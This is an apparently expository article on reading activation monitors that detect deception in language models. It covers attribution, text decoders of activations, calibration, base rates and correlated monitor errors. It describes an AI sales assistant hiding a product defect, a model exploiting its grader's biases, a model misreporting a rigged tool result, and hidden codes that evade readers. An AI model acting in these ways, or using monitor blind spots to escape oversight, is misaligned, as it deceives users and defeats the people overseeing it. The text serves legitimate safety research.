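Attribution methods divide a score among the inputs that produced it. For a linear monitor, the obvious way to do this is to assign wᵢxᵢ to entry i of the activation, because these amounts add up to the score.

The two-channel EEG example, with deception as the state, shows what can go wrong. The pattern is (1, 0), the filter is (1, 2), and the alarm goes off when the score is above zero. Suppose the laptop reply has the activation (0.5, 0.5). Its score is 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.5, and two-thirds of that comes from the second entry, which is unrelated to deception.

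In statistics, an entry that helps only by cancelling noise in another entry is called a suppressor variable. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) analyzes a two-variable problem like this one and shows that most of the popular attribution methods it examines give the suppressor some importance.

When the monitor is linear, more elaborate methods often divide the score in the same way. Integrated gradients, for example, adds up the score's sensitivity to each entry along a path from a baseline to the actual activation. With a baseline of zero, this gives exactly wᵢxᵢ. A deletion test also attributes two-thirds of the alarm to the second entry, because replacing that entry with its average value of zero lowers the score by 1.0.

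These results are wrong only as a description of deception. The second entry did move the score, and an engineer debugging the monitor would want to know that. But suppose that enthusiastic replies, even honest ones, somewhat resemble deceptive replies in the monitor's input. A good filter will correct for enthusiasm, so attribution might highlight the flat phrase "can ship tomorrow" because its lack of enthusiasm raised the score. A reader would probably conclude that the assistant lied about the delivery date. Haufe and his coauthors argued in *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness* (2024) that researchers should define the problem an explanation is meant to solve before designing a method.

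### Separating the signal from the distractor

Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks*, extended the distinction between filters and patterns to neural networks with many layers. They divide the input x into a signal s, which contributes to the output, and a distractor d, which does not. For a linear model, the usual attribution is then

wᵢxᵢ = wᵢsᵢ + wᵢdᵢ

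The distractor's terms cancel in the sum but remain in the attribution's individual entries. In the laptop alarm, the signal is (1.5, 0) and the distractor is (−1, 0.5). The distractor adds −1 to the first entry's contribution and +1 to the second's, so the total stays the same but the attribution badly misrepresents where the signal is.

Their method, PatternNet, estimates the signal from data as S(x), chosen so that the remainder x − S(x) is uncorrelated with the output y. If the estimate has the form S(x) = a·y, this condition gives the same a as Haufe and colleagues' transformation. PatternNet applies the transformation to each neuron, working back from the output toward the input. A companion method, PatternAttribution, multiplies the estimated signal by the weights to get contributions to the score.

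The table compares three assumptions about the signal in the laptop alarm.

| Assumption about the signal | Estimated signal | Contributions to the score of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation is signal | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 1.0) |
| The signal lies along the filter | (0.3, 0.6) | (0.3, 1.2) |
| The signal lies along the pattern | (1.5, 0) | (1.5, 0) |

Kindermans and colleagues also propose a way to grade such estimates without knowing the true signal. They remove the estimated signal and measure how strongly the best weighted sum of the remainder correlates with the output. The grade is 1 minus that correlation. In this example, removing the part along the filter leaves a correlation of 0.86 with the score, so the filter gets a grade of 0.14. The pattern gets the full grade of 1, because nothing in its remainder varies linearly with the score.

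Kindermans and colleagues found that in VGG16, an image classifier, learned directions captured more of the information about neurons' outputs than the neurons' own weights did. They concluded that the network operates largely in conditions where structured distractors matter. This makes it risky to interpret a nonlinear monitor from its gradients, which are the equivalent of a linear probe's weights.

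PatternNet still defines the signal by the monitor's output, which can be wrong. If the monitor had learned to detect sales talk, PatternNet would accurately show how sales talk appears in the activations. It therefore explains the monitor better, but it doesn't establish what the assistant was doing.

### Turning activations into text

Another approach is to train a language model to take activations as input and answer questions about them. *Activation Oracles* (2025) introduced these models, called activation oracles. An investigator could give an oracle the activation at the word "excellent" and ask what the assistant is withholding.

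A question can suggest its own answer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained oracles of this kind and found that simple wording changes raised or lowered their evaluation scores by up to 10%. The oracles also confidently made up answers. One described brand names when the activation came from a request about bypassing electronic locks.

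Their main method does without questions. A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives one activation, inserted into its prompt in place of a word, and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor reads only those paragraphs and tries to reproduce the activation. Training reduces the average squared error

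|h − ĥ|²

where h is the original activation and ĥ is the reconstruction. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for text that leads to a smaller error. In terms of sparse autoencoders, English replaces the learned dictionary of features.

Starting from plain copies made the training unstable, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. They had asked it to imagine what a language model would be processing at the end of each passage. After this first stage, the reconstructions explained 30–40% of the variance in the activations, and reinforcement learning raised this to 60–80%.

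These texts can contain information that a model doesn't report when it reads the original passage. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to infer hidden attributes, such as the native language of the writer of an essay in English. For almost all of 32 ways of asking, the model was more accurate from descriptions of four to eight of its own activations from the essay than from the essay itself.

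Training the verbalizer on squared error rewards it for describing whatever accounts for most of the variance, and deception may account for very little. Suppose half of the replies are deceptive, and deception moves the average activation by a tenth of the activations' typical distance from their mean. Deception then accounts for a quarter of 0.1², or 0.25%, of the variance. A verbalizer could leave it out and barely increase its error, while a filter could detect it easily if activations otherwise varied little in that direction. A description that doesn't mention deception is therefore only weak evidence that the assistant was honest.

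The choice of layer can also affect what an explanation leaves out. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit known biases in the model that graded its answers. Autoencoders for a layer just before the middle produced text about those biases. For a layer two-thirds of the way through, the text often mentioned particular biases but not the general idea of exploiting a grader.

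### Right about the theme, wrong about the details

The descriptions often contain false statements. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked claims about the text the model had been reading, claims about its general theme were correct more often than claims about names or quotations. For example, a description of a passage on Korean historical records named a source that the passage didn't mention. False claims did not become less common as training continued. The developers recommend reading the descriptions for themes and giving more weight to a specific claim if it recurs at several nearby tokens.

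In the laptop case, then, text about withholding product information would deserve more trust than text about a faulty battery. The investigator can check the battery claim against the inspection note, but nobody can check a claim about the assistant's intentions this way. The error rates for claims about the input may not apply to claims about intentions.

A description can contain a false claim and still produce a good reconstruction, so the reconstructor can miss errors. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested this on a publicly released autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B. Dingeto changed one specific claim at a time to a false alternative, much as one might change "battery" to "screen", and measured whether the reconstruction got worse. The reconstructions were good overall, but changing a claim made a detectable difference for only about 2% of the 1,517 claims. Reconstructions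 stayed good when he paraphrased the text and collapsed when he hid the content words, so they depended on the gist of the description.

The 2% is a lower bound because the test is insensitive. In a control, a related test recovered a topic only 28% of the time even though the activation was known to contain it. But ordinary probes also recovered little from a single activation, about 18% of the gist and 6% of the specific facts after correcting for chance. So the details the verbalizer missed were mostly absent from the activation, and it generated plausible ones instead.

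In small artificial datasets where Dingeto knew the content of every activation, all five runs of standard training produced private codes between the verbalizer and reconstructor, in which false phrases reliably conveyed other information. When he replaced the reconstructor with one trained separately, the share of false phrases that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims kept their effect.

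Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for codes in the descriptions from their own, much larger autoencoders. They paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so they found little sign of hidden messages. In some early runs without the initial training on summaries, the text became garbled while the reconstructions kept improving, and the researchers expect that enough further training could produce codes.

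Dingeto's remedy changes the model under study by training it alongside small linear classifiers that must be able to read chosen content from its activations. In Pythia-160M, a very small language model, a separately fitted probe could then distinguish the verbalizer's true claims about that content from its false ones with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 without the extra training. When he inserted false claims into descriptions while keeping the reconstruction score high, the probe still detected them with an AUROC of 0.95, while a probe on the ordinary model fell to 0.51.

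Here a filter checks an explanation, but it can do so only for content that the developer chose beforehand, such as whether a product has a known defect. Developers have not yet shown that the method works on large models.

### Using text to find a cause

A description can suggest what caused a behavior, and the investigator can then test the suggestion by other means. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with an answer from Claude Opus 4.6 that looked deceptive. A user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy.

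The text decoded from the model's activations suggested that it had calculated 491 before calling the tool and later relied on its own answer. References to deception appeared only at the token where the model misreported the result. The researchers interpreted this as evidence that the model had registered the mismatch but had not planned to deceive anyone. A separate method, which traces how features influence an output, supported the finding about the earlier calculation. A monitor could reasonably raise an alarm on this answer, but an investigator who treated it as a planned lie would try to fix the wrong problem.

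In another case, early versions of the same model sometimes replied to English prompts in Russian or another foreign language. In one example, the decoded text referred to the user as a Russian speaker even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. The researchers suspected that someone had translated prompts in the training data into English but left the replies untranslated, and they then found such examples.

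Investigators can also edit a description and check whether the model's behavior changes. In one test, the instructions offered the model a reward for even numbers, but the user asked for an odd one. The model usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the decoded text, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's activation at one token. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, while adding a random vector had a weaker effect. Since the edit didn't mention odd numbers, it had probably changed something that influenced the model's choice.

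An equivalent edit for the sales assistant would change "the customer should not learn about the fault" to "the customer should learn about the fault". If the assistant then disclosed the fault, the investigator would have evidence about the cause as well as the content. If it didn't, the investigator would learn much less. A similar edit to a poem's planned rhyme worked only about half the time, and the researchers suggest that the plan may have mattered more at another layer or been spread over several tokens.

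### Whether a monitor reads the original computation

Explanations of an alarm often assume that the monitor detected the process that produced the behavior. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a monitor's accuracy depends on detecting that process. The monitors predicted whether a model had changed its answer because of a user's hint or an instruction hidden in a tool's output. Each monitor was a small set of extra weights that became active only after the conversation, so it could read all the model's stored computations without altering them.

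They trained some monitors on the original run and others on runs in which the same model processed an altered version of the conversation. All the monitors had to predict what happened in the original run. The ranges below cover four models.

| What the monitor could use | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The original run | 0.96–0.98 |
| The same text packed into a single message | 0.95–0.97 |
| The same conversation after an added system prompt | 0.95–0.97 |
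| A paraphrased conversation | 0.87–0.91 |
| Only the margin between the model's two possible answers | 0.92–0.96 |

The original computations helped consistently but only a little, by at most 0.014 over the best altered version. The advantage was larger for conversations in which paraphrasing changed the model's behavior. The general content of those conversations can't determine the answer, so the details of the particular run matter more.

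A high AUROC therefore doesn't show that a monitor detects the cause of a behavior. Most of the accuracy could come from features of the conversation that the model would represent whenever it processed the same text. The laptop monitor might respond mainly to a mismatch between the inspection note and the reply, which anyone could see by reading both. That mismatch would justify an alarm, but an explanation of the score would then mostly describe the transcript. The investigator would still have to intervene on the original run to learn why the assistant hid the fault.

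### Whether detection and explanation conflict

*Decoding Hidden Deception in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) presents STATEWITNESS, a decoder that turns activations into readable text. Its mean AUROC for detecting deception was 0.916, higher than that of the probes it was compared with. Developers may therefore not have to choose between detection and explanation.

The result refutes the broad claim that an explainable monitor must be a worse detector. But the conflict between filters and patterns is narrower, since it concerns a single set of weights on the activations. A text decoder, with billions of weights and many outputs, can cancel the background in its early layers, as a filter does, and use its later layers to describe what remains.

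Beating a set of probes also doesn't show that the explanation improved detection. The decoder is far larger than the probes and can use nonlinear information, so a decoder of the same size that only answered yes or no might do as well or better. And since AUROC measures only the ranking, STATEWITNESS could rank the laptop reply correctly while its text wrongly identified the screen as the problem. Dingeto's results make this a realistic worry, since getting the gist right is enough for a good ranking. To show that one system works for both detection and explanation, researchers would have to grade its alarms and its specific claims separately.

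Anthropic already uses a system in which Claude assesses each conversation for harm right after replying and explains its judgment in one sentence (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*). At a false positive rate of 1%, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Again, these figures measure only the flags, not the explanations. The method suits misuse, where the suspect is the user, but an AI sales assistant that hides a defect from customers might also hide it in its self-assessment.

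Among simpler detectors, the more readable ones do seem to be less accurate. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose individual neurons in open models by what made them fire and what they contributed to the output. The neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples, but they steered the models about as well as trained methods did. This is roughly what we would expect if interpretable neurons behave more like patterns than like filters.

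The compute needed for decoding is another reason to keep a separate detector. A natural language autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for each activation it describes, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to decode every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. When they used decoded text to measure whether Claude Opus 4.6 recognized that it was being tested, they sampled 50 tokens per transcript. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, they found less awareness in the decoded text than in the model's written reasoning, because the relevant passage was short and the sample mostly missed it. A linear probe could have scored every token to help select which ones to decode.

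Anthropic's interpretability team has nevertheless moved toward such tools. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey explains that the company increasingly needs to find out why its models misbehave, and that newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, though Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

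## How to read a monitor's score

The reply that triggered the alarm about the laptop scored 1.5, above the threshold of zero. An operator can't tell from that score alone how likely it is that the assistant was deceptive, because the likelihood also depends on how common deception is.

### Scores as evidence

Suppose that honest activations have a bell-shaped distribution with mean m and covariance R, and that deceptive activations have the same distribution shifted by the pattern a. The likelihood ratio of an activation x is how many times more probable x is if the reply is deceptive than if it is honest. Apart from a constant, the logarithm of a bell-shaped density is −½(x − mean)ᵀR⁻¹(x − mean). When we subtract the honest version from the deceptive one, the terms that contain x twice cancel, because the covariances are equal. This leaves

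log likelihood ratio = aᵀR⁻¹x − aᵀR⁻¹(m + a/2)

The first term is the score of the filter R⁻¹a, and the second is a constant. A linear score is therefore a log likelihood ratio up to scale and offset. It measures how strongly the evidence favors one labeled class over the other, whatever the labels represent.

In the two-channel example, R⁻¹a is about 7.1 times the filter (1, 2) and the constant is zero, so the log likelihood ratio is about 7.1 times the score. The laptop reply's score of 1.5 gives a log likelihood ratio of 10.7, or a likelihood ratio of about 45,000. A score of zero, the threshold, gives a likelihood ratio of 1, so an alarm just above it is almost no evidence of deception. Overall, alarms are about 96 times as common for deceptive replies as for honest ones.

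A higher score is stronger evidence that a reply is deceptive, but it doesn't mean the reply is more deceptive. In this model the latent state is either 0 or 1, so every deceptive reply is equally deceptive, and their scores differ only because of the background. A reply that scores 3 therefore isn't twice as deceptive as one that scores 1.5.

If honest and deceptive scores have different spreads, a higher score may not be stronger evidence of deception. Suppose both are normally distributed, and honest scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, while deceptive scores have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. The likelihood ratio favors deception most strongly at a score of 4, by about 9 to 1. At a score of 8, it favors honesty by 45 to 1.

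### From a score to a probability

A logistic probe's output lies between 0 and 1, so it is easy to mistake for the probability of deception. To get that probability, we need Bayes' rule:

odds after seeing the score = odds before × likelihood ratio

The odds before seeing the score come from the base rate, the share of all responses that are deceptive. If a probe was trained on equal numbers of deceptive and honest examples, its output reflects even prior odds, so an output of 0.95 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 19. If only one response in 10,000 is deceptive, the probability that a response with this score is deceptive is about 0.2%.

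This calculation works only if the probe's outputs are calibrated. For example, about 80% of the examples with an output of 0.8 should be deceptive. Developers usually calibrate a probe by fitting a curve from its scores to the labels of examples not used in training. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) does this with a separate logistic regression for each probe.

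Calibration can fail on new data. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to recognize conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm. On six other datasets, the probes mostly underestimated the stakes, and they were especially poorly calibrated on texts about mental health. Each dataset contained equal numbers of high- and low-stakes cases, so even scores that were perfectly calibrated on it would need adjusting where the base rate is different.

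The most extreme scores are the hardest to calibrate. At a base rate of one in 10,000, a likelihood ratio of 45,000 would give the laptop reply an 82% chance of being deceptive. But this relies on the bell curve being accurate more than four standard deviations above the honest average. Suppose the developer has checked 1,000 independent honest replies and none scored 1.5 or more. With 95% confidence, we can conclude only that fewer than 0.3% of honest replies score that high. About half of deceptive replies do, so the data support a likelihood ratio of at least 167 for such scores. At the same base rate, that lower bound gives a probability of 1.6%.

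### When deception is rare

Suppose 100 out of a million responses are deceptive, and a monitor has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%, close to the figures first reported for Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe. It flags 95 of the deceptive responses and 9,999 of the others, so fewer than 1% of the responses it flags are deceptive. The table shows how this share changes with the base rate.

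| Deceptive responses per million | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 500,000 | 475,000 | 5,000 | 99% |

The last row is typical of a test set with equal numbers of each class. A developer who reported that 99% of alarms were true in such a test would badly mislead operators about what to expect in use.

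Doctors make a similar mistake. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives the example of a breast cancer test that catches 80% of cases and wrongly flags 10% of healthy women. If 1% of the women tested have cancer, only about 7% of those who test positive have it, but doctors often give the 80% figure instead. According to *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), major studies of the tools that courts use to assess defendants before trial usually report the area under the curve but rarely report the share of "high-risk" flags that are correct.

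A monitor can still be useful when 99% of its alarms are false. In the first row, reviewers would find 95% of the deception by reading 1% of the responses. But an operator shouldn't automatically treat each alarm as a lie. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500.

Nobody knows the base rate of deception in deployed models, and it is hard to estimate from the number of alarms. If the true false positive rate were 1.1% and the operator believed it was 1%, the operator would estimate about 1,160 deceptive responses per million instead of 100. Checking a random sample of alarms is a better way to learn what share are true, but the checkers need a way to recognize deception without the monitor.

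### Thresholds outside ordinary chat

Developers often set a threshold on ordinary chat because harmless examples are plentiful there, but the false positive rate can be much higher elsewhere. At the same threshold, the moving-average probe tested by Kramár and colleagues flagged 1% of ordinary coding prompts, 17% of harmless short questions about cybersecurity and 75% of harmless longer conversations about cybersecurity. If recall were 95% in all three settings, the likelihood ratio of an alarm would be about 95 for the coding prompts, 5.7 for the short questions and 1.3 for the longer conversations.

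Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested alarm thresholds for monitors of AI agents. In one experiment, an agent read a tool result containing an attacker's instruction, and monitors predicted whether it would carry out the instruction. Each test case included ten attempts. A monitor that averaged activations over the whole request had an AUROC of 0.922 on individual attempts. At a threshold meant to raise a false alarm on a safe attempt in at most 5% of cases, it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. Another monitor, which read only the last token, flagged 18.7% of cases at a threshold meant for 10%. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the probability of such a large excess would have been about 0.2%.

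An agent gives a monitor many chances to raise a false alarm. If each check has a false positive rate p and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n checks is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a monitor has a 5% chance of a false alarm on each check, and the checks are independent, it has a 40% chance of raising at least one false alarm in a task with ten checks. With a 1% rate per check, the chance is 63% in a task with 100 checks. An operator who pays for a review of each flagged task therefore needs to know the false alarm rate per task.

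Gao also shows how many harmless examples it takes to certify a threshold. If m independent examples all score below it, we can be 95% confident that the false positive rate is at most α when

m ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − α)

Calibrating a monitor to a false positive rate of 5% requires at least 59 independent harmless examples. In a test with web-browsing agents, Gao had only 23, too few even for a 10% rate, so the monitor's false positive rate was zero only because it never raised an alarm. The one-in-10,500 rate from the base-rate example would require about 31,500 independent examples.

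### Monitors fitted with few positive examples

Confirmed cases of a model deceiving for its own reasons may be scarce. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) tested whether a developer can make up for this with many harmless (negative) examples. They trained probes to detect spam emails and dishonest answers from the MASK benchmark, using between 1 and 150 positive examples. They compared balanced training sets with sets that had 1,750 negative examples for spam or 340 for dishonesty.

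The table shows the average gain from the extra negatives for the five best types of probe. Recall is measured at a 1% false positive rate, and the text-message results come from probes trained on emails.

| Test | Positive examples | Change in AUROC | Change in recall (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | 1–10 | +0.045 | +9.3 |
| Spam emails | 50–150 | 0.000 | +1.5 |
| Dishonest answers | 1–10 | +0.055 | +3.4 |
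| Dishonest answers | 50–150 | +0.007 | +4.1 |
| Spam text messages | 1–10 | +0.012 | −3.1 |
| Spam text messages | 50–150 | −0.011 | −5.9 |

Extra negatives may help because, under the linear model, honest examples are enough to estimate the covariance if both classes share it. The developer then needs deceptive examples only to estimate the difference of means. But the advantage did not clearly carry over to text messages, and spam is a much simpler concept than deception.

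Tyagi and Heimersheim also had a language model write additional spam examples. Doubling the positives this way helped about as much as doubling them with real examples, but increasing them ten- or twentyfold made the probes worse on average, perhaps because the probes learned the language model's style.

A monitor fitted this way can have a well-measured false positive rate and a very uncertain recall. If it catches all three confirmed cases that the developer held back for testing, its true recall could still be as low as 37% at 95% confidence. If it catches ten out of ten, the lower limit is 74%.

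### Common misreadings

Reflexes and role-play can also produce a high score, so a high score does not prove intent. Smith and colleagues compare the problem to interpreting a dog that whines to go outside and then plays in the garden. The dog may be deceiving its owner, or it may have learned that whining gets the door opened. Giving up when the owner looks skeptical would suggest that the dog is responding to what the owner believes. To infer intent in the laptop case, an investigator would have to vary what the assistant thinks the customer knows and what the assistant stands to gain, and find that the concealment changes accordingly.

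It is just as risky to infer honesty from a low score. The likelihood ratio of not raising an alarm is

(1 − recall) / (1 − false positive rate)

The falsification probe in *AgentDecept* caught 18.9% of deceptive runs at a 1% false positive rate. At those rates, the absence of an alarm multiplies the odds of deception by 0.82, a reduction of less than a fifth. The real reduction is probably even smaller, because the 1% rate is per turn and a harmless run has many turns that could trigger a false alarm. To treat the absence of an alarm as good evidence of honesty, an operator would need a monitor with high recall at the threshold in use, measured on the kind of deception in question.

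Some tools color each token by its score, but the brightest word may not be where the lie is. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) shows this coloring for two transcripts that differ only in whether the system prompt describes a deceptive or an honest persona. The same words get different scores, so the colors reflect the context. A bright word can also mislead. McKenzie and colleagues' probe rated a question about leaving by the "emergency exit" to collect a food delivery as high-stakes, and changed its rating when they removed the word "emergency".

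Training labels also make it harder to locate a lie from a monitor's scores, because they usually apply to a whole conversation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) points out that ordinary training raises the scores of a harmless opening if some conversations that begin that way turn harmful. To locate a lie, an investigator could replace one false statement with a true one, keep everything else the same, and check that the score falls at that statement. The investigator would also check that changing unrelated statements doesn't lower the score there.

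A neuron with a large weight may not be a "deception neuron". In the two-channel example, the larger weight belongs to the channel with no signal. Weights also depend on units. If we multiply one entry of the activation by ten and divide its weight by ten, the score stays the same. Before calling a neuron a "deception neuron", a researcher should show that its activity differs between deceptive and honest examples that are otherwise alike, that the difference holds for new topics, and that changing its activity changes the deception.

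Finally, two monitors that agree may be making the same mistake. For error rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation ρ between the errors, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the share of cases in which both are wrong as

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two monitors have error rates of 10% and 5% and their errors are independent, both would be wrong in 0.5% of cases. Gorbett and colleagues had pairs of language models judge the same false claims and found an average correlation of 0.28 between the errors of the models' probes. That correlation would raise the share to 2.3%. The correlation was 0.25 for the models' text answers, so reading activations did not make the errors more independent.

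Adding more monitors helps less than one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate that n judges whose errors have an average correlation ρ are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Their ten language-model judges, with a correlation of 0.21, were worth about 3.5. Among Natarajan and colleagues' deception probes, the scores of six had correlations of 0.84 to 0.97 with one another. If their errors are equally correlated, the six are worth little more than one. To count agreement as extra evidence, an operator should first measure on labeled examples how often the monitors are wrong together.

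### Adding a second check

A developer can run a low-compute probe on every response and send only the suspicious ones to a check that uses more compute. *Agentic Security* (2026) explains that if the two checks' errors are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply.

In the base-rate example with 100 deceptive responses in a million, the probe sends the second check 95 true alarms and 9,999 false ones. Suppose that check also has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. If its errors are independent of the probe's, about 90 true alarms and 100 false ones remain, so 47% are true. If the errors have a correlation of 0.28, the second check repeats 29% of the probe's false alarms instead of 1%. About 2,870 false alarms remain, and only 3% of the alarms are true. A developer should test the second check on the probe's own false alarms, because its false positive rate could be much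 lower on ordinary responses.

Checks of different types may share fewer errors. Cunningham and colleagues tested monitors on attempts to trick a model into giving dangerous information. They found that a probe's scores were less correlated with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores were with each other. They combined a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of conversations to the classifier, and the combined system flagged 0.05%. It used about a fortieth of the compute needed to run a similar classifier on everything.

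McKenzie and colleagues' best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases at a 1% false positive rate, but they argue that a first stage can tolerate a much higher false positive rate because its false alarms only use extra computation. They sent the cases nearest the median score to a language model and averaged its score with the probe's, which usually worked better than the probe alone. They don't recommend selecting cases this way in deployment. When deception is rare, almost all the cases near the median are honest, so it makes more sense to send every case above a low threshold.

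These results concern dangerous requests and high-stakes conversations, which a second model can often recognize from the text. A lie may be impossible to detect from the text alone, so a second check for deception needs other evidence. In the laptop example, that could be the inspection note, the assistant's answers to follow-up questions, or a text decoder's description of the assistant's activations.

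### What an alarm report should contain

A report on the laptop alarm might look like this, with invented figures.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Score | 1.5, higher than in any of 1,000 honest sales conversations |
| Threshold | 0, set on ordinary chat and applied once per conversation |
| False positive rate on comparable data | 3% of the 1,000 sales conversations, compared with 1% of ordinary chats |
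| Fitting data | The same model's replies with and without an instruction to hide a product defect |
| Description | "Withholding product information", from a text decoder that was right about 80% of themes and 30% of details in tests |

The reader can tell from the score and the sales conversations that this alarm is stronger evidence than one that barely crosses the threshold. The fitting data are a reason to think the monitor may detect instructed concealment better than spontaneous concealment. If the operator has checked past alarms, the report should also give the share that were true.

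Gao's list of what any claim about a monitor should specify adds several items that matter when comparing monitors, including what information was available to a text monitor at the same moment, whether the false positive rate is per message or per task, and the burden each alarm imposes.

The decoder's description needs its own measure of reliability because the monitor's accuracy doesn't measure whether the description is right. Researchers have begun to study this for activation oracles, as in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026). If nobody has measured the decoder's reliability, or the false positive rate on comparable conversations, the entry should be "unknown", because a figure from ordinary chat would make the alarm look more trustworthy than it is.
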